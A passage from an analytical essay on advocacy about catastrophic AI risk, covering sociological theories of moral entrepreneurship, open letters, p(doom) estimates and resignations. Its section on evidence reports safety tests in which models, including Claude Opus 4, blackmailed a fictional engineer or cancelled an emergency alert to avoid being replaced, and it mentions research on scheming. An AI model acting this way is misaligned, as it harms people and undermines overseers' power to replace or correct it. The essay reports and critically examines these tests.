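# Moral Entrepreneurship and Advocacy About Catastrophic AI Risk

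## What a moral entrepreneur is, and who campaigns about AI catastrophe

Moral entrepreneurs are people or groups who campaign for a new rule or stricter enforcement of an existing one because they believe some conduct is wrong or dangerous. The sociologist Howard Becker introduced the term in *Outsiders* (1963). Scholars have since applied it to campaigners against alcohol, slavery, smoking and drunk driving.

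People who campaign about catastrophic AI risk fit this description. They believe that AI could cause mass death, lasting loss of human control or comparable harm, and that it is dangerous for companies to race to build ever more capable systems. Some speak of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. Their demands range from more research funding to a ban on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Calling them moral entrepreneurs doesn't imply that they are right or wrong.

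### Becker's account of rules and crusades

Criminologists before Becker mostly asked why some people break rules, while Becker asked where the rules come from. In a passage that the Open University uses in its course material, he argued that "social groups create deviance by making the rules whose infraction constitutes deviance". He meant that harm alone does not produce a rule, not that rule-breaking has no victims. Somebody has to notice the harm, bring it to other people's attention and keep pushing until a legislature or some other body acts. Becker called that work enterprise.

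In *Outsiders*, the typical rule creator, the person who pushes for new rules, is a crusading reformer who sees an evil, finds the existing rules inadequate and is not satisfied until better ones exist. Becker thought that many crusaders had humanitarian motives. Prohibitionists, for example, believed that drinkers would live better without drink. But crusades also attract allies with other motives. Becker noted that some industrialists backed Prohibition because they expected it to make their workers easier to manage.

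Reformers care about ends and tend to leave the drafting of laws to specialists, who can then write their own interests into the text. Becker took his example from the criminologist Edwin Sutherland, whose 1950 study of crusaders also appears in the encyclopedia entry *Legislation of Morality*. Sutherland examined the "sexual psychopath" laws that many American states passed after public alarm over sex crimes. Psychiatrists advised the committees that prepared these laws, which treated offenders as psychiatric cases.

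Becker calls the people who apply a rule once it exists rule enforcers. A police officer or an inspector may have no strong feelings about the rule, but their job depends on it, so they need to show that the job is worth doing. Becker observed that enforcement agencies therefore tend to claim that their work is bringing the problem under control, while also claiming that the problem is as bad as ever and calls for more effort (and usually more money).

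Crusaders who have given years to a cause lose their occupation when it succeeds. Some stop campaigning. Others find a new evil to fight, or decide that the new rule does not work well enough and begin again, by now as professionals with an office and paid staff. Among defeated movements, Becker cited the Townsend Movement, a Depression-era campaign for old-age pensions, which gave up its original mission to keep itself going, and the Prohibition Party, which held to its increasingly unpopular mission.

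Becker's main case was the Marihuana Tax Act, which Congress passed in 1937. He argued that the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, which already enforced the laws on opiates, became a rule creator as well when it supplied newspapers and magazines with alarming material about marijuana and then pressed for the Act. Donald Dickson worked from much the same events but disputed the motive. In *Bureaucracy and Morality* (1968), he argued that the bureau was defending its budget and powers more than a moral conviction. An observer can often establish that an organisation campaigned and that it gained from campaigning, but it is much harder to establish whether it campaigned for the sake of the gain.

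Becker's scheme fits AI campaigners imperfectly. His crusaders usually have higher social status than the people whose conduct they want to change, as middle-class reformers did compared with working-class drinkers. AI campaigners mostly target some of the richest companies in the world, and many of them work or used to work at those companies. Not all campaigners want a rule, either. An institute that asks only for more research into making AI safe is a moral entrepreneur in a loose sense at best, though others may use its findings in their own crusades.

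### Why the term sounds like an insult

Few campaigners would call themselves "moral entrepreneurs", partly because Becker described the crusader as fervent, often self-righteous, and willing to use any means. According to *Legislation of Morality*, the term appeared alongside "victimless crimes" and "moral panics" in the labelling theories of the 1960s, which dealt with how societies come to treat some people as deviant. A moral panic is a burst of public concern that an analyst judges out of proportion to the threat. Sociologists in that tradition often picked cases in which they thought the rule did more damage than the conduct, so a reader who meets the term there will naturally assume that the next crusade is also misguided.

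In *We Are All Entrepreneurs Now*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2008) traced how the word "entrepreneur" spread from business into the social sciences. He found that people associate it with pioneering and problem solving, but also with greed, cunning and opportunism. Yet scholars have used the label for people they admire. Pozen points out that the judge and legal theorist Richard Posner named Martin Luther King as an exemplary moral entrepreneur.

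Calling someone a moral entrepreneur does not settle whether their cause is just, as the history of American reform shows. To a surprising extent, the same people campaigned to end slavery and the sale of alcohol. *Abolitionism*, an essay on libertarianism.org, lists several. Theodore Weld was a temperance activist before he became one of the most effective campaigners against slavery. The philanthropist Gerrit Smith and the businessmen Lewis and Arthur Tappan worked for both causes, and Wendell Phillips returned to temperance after the Civil War and gave speeches for prohibition. They brought the same fervour to each campaign. Almost everyone now thinks they were right about slavery, but the United States repealed national Prohibition in 1933.

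If AI campaigners are zealous, well funded or selective with evidence, that may be a reason to check their claims more carefully. But neither these traits nor the campaigners' sincerity can show whether the danger is real. Judging that requires evidence about AI systems and the people who build and use them.

### Norm entrepreneurs and the life cycle of a norm

Becker's crusaders typically want a law. Many campaigners also want people to feel that a kind of conduct is unacceptable, whether or not a law forbids it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such people norm entrepreneurs in a 1996 article, *Social Norms and Social Roles*. As Pozen summarises the argument, existing norms are often more fragile than they look. Many people follow a norm that they privately dislike because they would suffer for defying it alone. A norm entrepreneur can exploit this by signalling commitment to change,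 building a coalition, making defiance easier and making the new behaviour more rewarding. Small shifts may then set off larger ones, which Sunstein called a norm bandwagon, or society may revise the norm quickly, which he called a norm cascade.

AI is a plausible example. For years a researcher who talked about human extinction risked ridicule from colleagues. When Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, left Google in 2023 and began to warn about the technology in public, it became less risky for a junior researcher to voice the same worry. Sunstein's theory does not establish how many people had been keeping quiet.

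Political scientists applied the idea of moral entrepreneurship to relations between states. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and divide its life cycle into three stages.

In the first stage, emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade an initial group of states. They need an organisation to work from, and a name and frame for the issue that other people will take up. They may also have to behave badly on purpose. Suffragettes broke windows and refused to pay taxes because they were contesting the existing standard of proper behaviour. If enough states adopt the norm, it passes a tipping point and the second stage, the cascade, begins. States then follow one another because of pressure to conform, a wish for international legitimacy and their leaders'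 desire for self-esteem. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it, just as few people today debate whether women should vote.

Women's suffrage is their best-documented case. After the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty countries to adopt it. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including some with no domestic movement demanding it. Support for banning anti-personnel land mines spread far faster. About 60 countries supported a ban by May 1997, and by their count 124 had accepted the Ottawa treaty that December. In both cases, the tipping point came when roughly a third of the world's countries had accepted the norm.

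That fraction is only a rough guide. Finnemore and Sikkink themselves say that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or can predict when they will, and they stress that many norms never do. They add that some states matter more than others. A state is critical if the norm's purpose fails without it, and for land mines this meant the states that produced or used them. The land mine ban still spread without the United States. A ban on superintelligence could tolerate far fewer holdouts, since one country with enough computing power and skilled engineers could defeat its purpose. By this criterion the United States and China are critical states, and a hundred signatures from countries without advanced AI companies could not replace theirs.

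The term "norm entrepreneur" is no more of an endorsement than "moral entrepreneur", though it sounds kinder. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that people who promote a norm never consider it bad, and that even slavery was supported by a belief that it was appropriate. Pozen finds that the literature mostly describes respectable people pressing for reasonable changes, and credits Richard Posner and others with reminding readers that "bad-norm entrepreneurs" compete with them.

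### What a claim consists of

Both theories describe what campaigners do over years. To examine a single speech or pamphlet one needs a finer tool, and the sociology of social problems has one. Claims-making is the work of persuading others that a condition is a problem and that something must be done about it. In a 1987 article on the American campaign over missing children, *Rhetoric in Claims-Making*, the sociologist Joel Best borrowed the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments and divided a claim into three parts:

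- **Grounds** are statements about what is happening. They include a definition of the problem, typical examples and estimates of its size.
- **Warrants** are the values that make the grounds matter. They connect the facts to a demand.
- **Conclusions** are what the campaigner wants people or governments to do.

In Best's case, the grounds included stories of murdered children and an estimate that strangers abducted 50,000 children a year. The warrant was that children are precious and blameless. The conclusions included better police procedures and public awareness. In 1985, reporters at the *Denver Post* showed that the actual number was a small fraction of the estimate. This weakened the grounds but not the warrant, and one may still think that the police should search quickly for a missing child.

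A typical claim about AI has the same parts. The grounds might be that AI systems are quickly becoming more capable and that in some tests they have deceived the people testing them. The warrant might be that no company may risk people's lives without their consent. The conclusion might be a licensing law. But someone can accept these grounds and this warrant and reach a different conclusion, for example that a careful company should build the most advanced systems before careless ones do. Much of the history of AI campaigning consists of disputes over the remedy among people who agree about the danger.

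### From a small institute to international summits

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first aim was to bring about superhuman AI sooner. Within a few years Yudkowsky concluded that such an AI would probably be lethal unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute changed course. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed at Cambridge in 2012. In these years advocates called almost entirely for research.

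The circle widened in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and a group that included the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Future of Life Institute. Money and recruits came increasingly from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The network of researchers, donors and organisations that formed around the issue is now usually called the AI safety community. Some of its members went into business. OpenAI launched in 2015 with safety among its stated purposes, and several of its staff left to start Anthropic in 2021 with the same concern.

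OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the campaign reached the general public within months. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence warning about extinction, and Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the protest group PauseAI. In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

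Progress after that was uneven. California's legislature passed a safety bill for large AI models in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a lighter one, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. That year Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares also published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for an international halt, and the Future of Life Institute went from calling for a pause to calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Meanwhile, governments dropped the word "safety" from the titles of the summits that followed Bletchley, which included an AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, a norm against building superintelligence had many entrepreneurs but had not yet reached a cascade.

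| Kind of actor | Examples | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Research institutes | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; MIRI | Mostly more research, and advice to governments. MIRI now wants an international halt. |
| Donors | Jaan Tallinn; Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | More research and trained staff, and increasingly regulation. Tallinn also supported the 2023 call for a pause. |
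| Campaign groups | PauseAI; Future of Life Institute; ControlAI, a group that lobbies legislators | A pause, or a ban on superintelligence. |
| Company staff and leaders | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei; OpenAI's leaders in 2023; former employees of both companies | Regulation, usually beginning with disclosure. OpenAI's leaders also floated an agreed limit on the yearly growth of capability. Former employees want protection for whistleblowers. |
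| Politicians | Scott Wiener, author of the two California bills; Rishi Sunak, host at Bletchley; Senator Bernie Sanders | Regulation (Wiener), research and testing by the state (Sunak), a moratorium on new data centres (Sanders). |

These categories overlap. Tallinn is a donor who also helped to found two of the organisations above, and Sanders has several reasons for his moratorium, including jobs and electricity. The demands also differ. A pause nominally has an end, a ban lasts until someone meets the conditions for lifting it, and a slower pace lets companies go on building. Reports that call all of these people "doomers" leave out that some would regard the others' remedies as useless or even harmful.

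### The quarrel with advocates on present harms

Another group of critics was pressing for rules on AI well before ChatGPT, but on different grounds. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. In 2021 Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which warned about the biases, environmental costs and misleading fluency of large language models. Gebru had already lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper.

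These researchers are also moral entrepreneurs in Becker's sense, but many of them regard the catastrophe campaign as an obstacle. When the call for a pause came out in 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written *Stochastic Parrots*, replied that it focused on a hypothetical future and ignored what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking data without consent, flooding the public with synthetic media and concentrating power. They also thought that talk of all-powerful machines overstated what the products could do and drew attention away from the people who build and sell them.

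Those who put catastrophe first answer that a large enough harm deserves attention even if it is unlikely, and that an irreversible one has to be addressed before it happens. They can add that a society can worry about two things at once. Critics reply that legislators' time and research money are limited, and that a harm whose probability nobody can measure should not take priority over documented injuries.

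The disagreement is therefore partly about evidence and partly about how to weigh uncertain disasters against certain injustices. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that the usual division between near-term and long-term concerns hides these differences, because it combines several separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme. A person may care about severe harms and still insist on strong evidence for them. The two camps are sometimes closer on remedies than their language suggests. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors agreed with the call for a pause on at least one point, that AI output should be marked so that people can recognise it.

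## How public warnings about AI are made

Since 2023, campaigners have mostly warned the public about AI through open letters, each a short text followed by a long list of signatories. The text describes a harm, often compares it with something people already fear, and usually asks somebody to act. The names are meant to persuade readers who cannot judge the technology themselves.

### Four open texts

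*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter described "an out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds", a phrase Mila quoted in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. A few days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and companies could keep selling their existing products. The demand was precise enough for outsiders to check whether a company had met it, and no leading company did. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, announced his own AI company that July.

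The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came out two months after the first. It is a single 22-word sentence and contains no demand specific enough for anyone to check whether it was followed.

By October 2025 the Future of Life Institute had moved from calling for a pause to calling for a ban. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists widely agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The preamble lists economic obsolescence first, then loss of freedom and dignity, national security risks, and finally extinction, so people with very different politics can find a reason to sign. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief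 strategist. The statement does not specify who would declare a scientific consensus or how much public support would count as strong.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies wrote that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, and no company or country wants to slow down alone. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

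| Text | Date | Key wording | Demand | Signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | March 2023 | AI may pose "profound risks to society and humanity" | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 1,100 at first, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio | No leading company paused. |
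| *Statement on AI Risk* | May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction "should be a global priority" | No specific policy | Hundreds of researchers and public figures, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Governments took up the subject. The Bletchley summit met that November. |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | October 2025 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in" | A conditional ban | More than 71,000, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon | No country adopted a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill in September 2026. |
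| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | "A real risk" that AI outruns human understanding or control | US support for developing ways to slow AI development | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. President Trump opposed pacing. |

### The 22-word statement, part by part

Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". Joel Best divides a claim into grounds, warrants and conclusions, and the statement leaves out much of this.

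"Statement on AI Risk" offers only one phrase, "the risk of extinction from AI", as grounds for concern. It treats the risk as a given and includes no mechanism, probability or date. A signatory who thought the chance of extinction was 1 percent and another who thought it was 90 percent could both accept the wording.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war gives readers a sense of scale in place of the missing estimate, because they already know that nuclear war would be terrible. They also know that governments accept some responsibility for preventing it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, made this point in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, arguing that the world had cooperated to reduce nuclear risks and should make the same effort on AI. The comparison is weak evidence, however, because pandemics and nuclear weapons have already killed many people, while extinction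 by AI is a forecast.

The warrant, that governments should try to prevent everyone's death, can go unstated because hardly anybody disagrees with it. The conclusion only ranks AI risk as a "global priority", without specifying a policy. Making it a priority could mean funding research, licensing companies or negotiating a treaty, and the head of an AI company could agree with the statement and keep building AI.

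The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk did not commit its signatories to any action, which helps explain why Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Altman had not signed the earlier pause letter, which would have required him to hold back any successor to GPT-4.

The center explained that people found the most severe risks hard to talk about and that it wanted to open up discussion. It did so in a preamble more than twice as long as the statement, as DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Leaving out policy helped with that modest aim, but it also left room for suspicion. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked on the same day whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

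Later speakers chose comparisons that favour a particular remedy. In his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI likened AI that improves AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, which implies that people must intervene before it starts. His colleague Alex Zhao recalled that the Manhattan Project's scientists tested the atomic bomb despite a fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. In his comparison, the danger comes from the race between countries. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, reversed the usual argument for racing against China. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own adversary'* (2026) quotes him telling New York City councillors that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, was "everyone's adversary" and might one day be more powerful than China.

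### What signatures can prove

Signatures on a public warning are evidence of support only if they are real. The pause letter soon listed people who had never signed it, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The Center for AI Safety confirmed the signatories of its statement by email or personal contact.

Both organisations wrote that they wanted to create "common knowledge". In the technical sense, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. A public list lets worried researchers see that others share their concern, and could set off the kind of norm bandwagon that Sunstein described. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, applied the idea to rivals, arguing that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies can see that the others also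 want to slow down.

Counts of signatures are easy to misread. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on the day of publication, contains 1,134 entries, but readers cannot check the 267 that are anonymous. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz passed on a tally by company that took staff totals from LinkedIn. In that tally, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Many of the others may not have seen the letter within a day, so these low shares do not mean that they disagreed. The signatories are also not representative of their colleagues. Mowshowitz thought that the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and much of the letter's weight comes from names such as OpenAI's chief scientist,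 Jakub Pachocki.

People who sign the same text may believe different things. David Clyde of OpenAI commented that he was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that an attempt at pacing "could do more harm than good if done without proper care", and signed because he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one. The Decoder also observed that the signatories did not agree with each other. Their names are good evidence that over a thousand insiders want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence for any particular estimate of the danger.

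### The stated probability

Some campaigners do give an estimate. People in AI circles half-jokingly use the name p(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The number expresses how strongly the person believes this will happen. It can't be a frequency, like the share of flights that crash, because there are no known past civilisations that built superintelligence to count. It is also nearly impossible to check. Forecasters can test whether events they gave a 10 percent chance happened about a tenth of the time, but they can't do this for an event that happens at most once and might leave nobody alive to check the forecast.

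People who state a p(doom) are often estimating the chances of different events. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. A month later, his former colleague Jacob Coxon testified before the New York City Council. Dugan reported in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Coxon thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control to AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. These estimates are not directly comparable, because Hubinger's is for the death of everyone within ten years, while Coxon's is for loss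 of control at an unspecified time if AI stays on its current path.

That condition matters more than it may seem. Suppose, for simplicity, that AI can cause a catastrophe only if somebody builds superintelligence. Then the probability of catastrophe within ten years is

P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe if superintelligence).

One person believes there is a 20 percent chance of superintelligence within a given period, and a 50 percent chance that it would be catastrophic. Another is certain it will arrive in that period but sees only a 10 percent chance of it ending badly. Both will say that their p(doom), or probability of an AI catastrophe, is 10 percent, though only the second expects superintelligence to go well if it is built. If an interviewer asks the first person only about the danger once superintelligence exists, that person will answer 50 percent without having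 changed their mind. Surveys that combine such answers have the same problem unless they specify the outcome, the period and the conditions.

Stating a number can still be useful. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who writes scenarios of AI's future, revised his published probabilities after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared. He called them guesses, and said he valued numbers because he could check them for consistency and adjust them in light of evidence. Readers can at least see the direction and size of the change in his views.

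In public argument, giving a number mainly shows that a person takes the danger seriously. At the New York hearing, council speaker Julie Menin asked four companies to quantify the worst case. OpenAI's witness, Morgan Dwyer, said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent because none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin concluded that no company there could quantify the risk. Dwyer had a point, since even a very low estimate would justify precautions against a danger this large. But the exact figure matters for deciding how much to give up, such as whether to delay a medicine that AI might help find.

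### The insider who resigns

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He was 75 and had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He also said Google had acted responsibly.

Jacob Coxon was 27 and little known outside his field when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The Associated Press reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

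Readers may take a resignation more seriously than an outsider's essay because an insider may know things that outsiders don't, and because someone who gives up a good job presumably means what they say. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, addressed both reasons. He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", and denied that this was a marketing stunt. In Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he added that he had left after four months, before any of his shares in the company vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising its value.

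The reaction to Coxon's warning went further than his evidence supported. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared what the race would make companies do later. He was reporting his colleagues' beliefs and his own prediction, not exposing a specific act of wrongdoing. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that his prediction was correct.

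Publicity also favors alarmed researchers, because one who concludes that the danger is exaggerated has no reason to resign over it and would make no headlines by staying. Hubinger's case partly answers this objection, because he kept his job while publicly agreeing with Coxon and adding that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The two men disagreed about whether a worried person should keep working there. Coxon had considered moving to a safety role, but he said in Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon* that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race".

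In 2024, current and former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, and they asked for protection from retaliation (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Coxon's resignation gave such demands a larger audience. Within days, three senators with very different views on AI were backing the same bill (The News International, *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress*, 2026). The New York City Council soon introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers.

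### The blunt book and the case for plain speech

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their central claim in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers make a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than designing it piece by piece. Because the engineers don't understand what goes on inside, the AI ends up with goals that nobody chose. In their view, a superintelligence with such goals would want resources that people need and would be able to take them, and humanity could not learn from the mistake and try again. They conclude that governments should agree to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, monitor large stocks of AI chips and enforce the agreement by force if necessary.

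*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no "may" or percentage in its title, and "anyone" is the most important word. Many people in the industry fear superintelligence but want their own company or country to build it first. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, even a careful winner would die with everyone else, so there is no reason to race. But the certainty of their claim also makes it easy to reject. Someone who agrees with Hubinger's estimate might favour drastic action and still think the title is false. The claim also has no date, so Yudkowsky and Soares can't miss a deadline, but outsiders have no early way to test it.

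Soares has long urged others who share his fears to speak as plainly as he does. He argues that when people who think everyone may die talk about "challenges", listeners reasonably infer that they are not very worried. He applied this standard to *Pacing the Frontier* clause by clause, in comments that Mowshowitz reproduced. The letter begins with the hope that AI could create a "dramatically better future". Soares objected that experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or more than 90 percent, and that a bridge would close at once if experts disagreed about it in this way. He thought that "emerging risks" let the public think of hacking incidents while signatories thought of extinction, and that "security measures" suggested ordinary precautions could contain a superintelligence. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop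 before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

Mowshowitz shared most of Soares's fears but defended the letter. He thought it could not have said more without losing important signatories, and that many would not have signed if it had used the word "stop". The letter separated preparing to slow down from actually slowing down, used "pace" instead of the more contentious "pause", and did not spell out the full danger. This allowed people to sign even if they doubted that the time to slow down had come. Mowshowitz also read the reference to work "already underway" as an attempt to win over the White House, whereas Soares thought companies were pretending to have matters under control.

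The signatory list supports each of them on one point. Coxon and Hubinger signed in July, and six weeks later they wrote far more alarming things than the letter had said. Coxon complained that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". Soares was therefore right that the letter understated what some of its signatories believed. But a letter in Coxon's words would probably have lost Hadfield's and Sawyer's signatures, and perhaps the companies' endorsement. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

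Others did adopt moderate language. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to "pace the frontier" together. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) describes it as a call to deliberately slow capability development until safety research can catch up, which goes well beyond what the employees had asked for in July.

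The employees had addressed their request to the federal government, which was less receptive. After the November elections, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports AI regulation, described Trump in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* as strongly against pacing. That month, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the small federal division that tests new AI systems had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

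Using a vague verb also postponed an argument about what slowing down would involve. In late November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI proposed measuring the pace of progress by how well models predict text during pretraining. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI* considered limits on computing power and longer safety tests before release. It counted only the limits as pacing, because a company that delays a release can keep building more capable models in the meantime.

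## How evidence is chosen and retold

Any claim that AI is dangerous needs supporting facts, which Joel Best called grounds. Campaigners take these facts from laboratory tests, surveys, trials and accidents. A finding often passes through a company's report, several news stories and a video or petition before the public hears of it, and each teller shortens it.

A campaigner who repeats a frightening result and leaves out a reassuring one is selecting evidence, which is different from reporting a result that never occurred. Readers can catch an invented result by looking up the source, but they will catch selection only if they also notice what else the source contains. Some selection is unavoidable because a long report can't fit into a headline. It misleads when the missing part would have changed the reader's conclusion.

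### From blackmail to murder

When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published the results of the model's safety tests. In one test, researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read the company's emails. The emails revealed that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. Fortune (2025) called the experiment "highly engineered". The researchers encouraged the model to think about the long-term consequences of its actions, and left it no real options besides accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail.

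The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84 percent of runs, even when told that its replacement would have similar values. When researchers gave it more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. A month later, Anthropic published a study of sixteen models from several companies, in which the highest blackmail rate was 96 percent.

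These percentages measure how often a model resorted to blackmail when the researchers had removed almost every other way to avoid replacement. They don't measure how often AI systems blackmail people in ordinary use, and Anthropic said it knew of no case of that happening.

Most news articles mentioned that the company was fictional, but their headlines often didn't. Fox Business' headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it*, doesn't mention a test, although the article explains the setup. Ynetnews' headline, *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators*, replaced the fictional engineer with the people who had built the model. Someone who read only these headlines would have thought that an AI had threatened real people.

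The biggest change came in a video by Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel about AI safety has more than 300,000 subscribers. In the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, he recalled that his video about the blackmail experiment had flopped at first. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", because of a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. He was speaking at an event for video makers, some of whom AI safety groups pay.

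The detail was probably a second scenario in the broader study, in which an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would have brought help. Many models canceled it. Anthropic acknowledged that this setup was even more contrived than the first. Spartz therefore had some basis for the word, but nothing in the title indicated that the victim was fictional. The title kept the most frightening part of the finding, that a model may harm a person to avoid being replaced, but left out the conditions under which this happened.

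A retelling can also make a finding milder. In its own summary, The Inquirer said a chatbot "suggested it could resort to blackmail", but in the test the model made the threat.

### What a contrived test can show

Researchers disagree about how much such experiments prove, even when people report them accurately. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised research on "scheming", meaning that an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, so they have no obvious reason to play down the danger.

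They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird". Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively, but they did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded all of his own chimpanzee's exchanges with its trainers and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the right signs. After he published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

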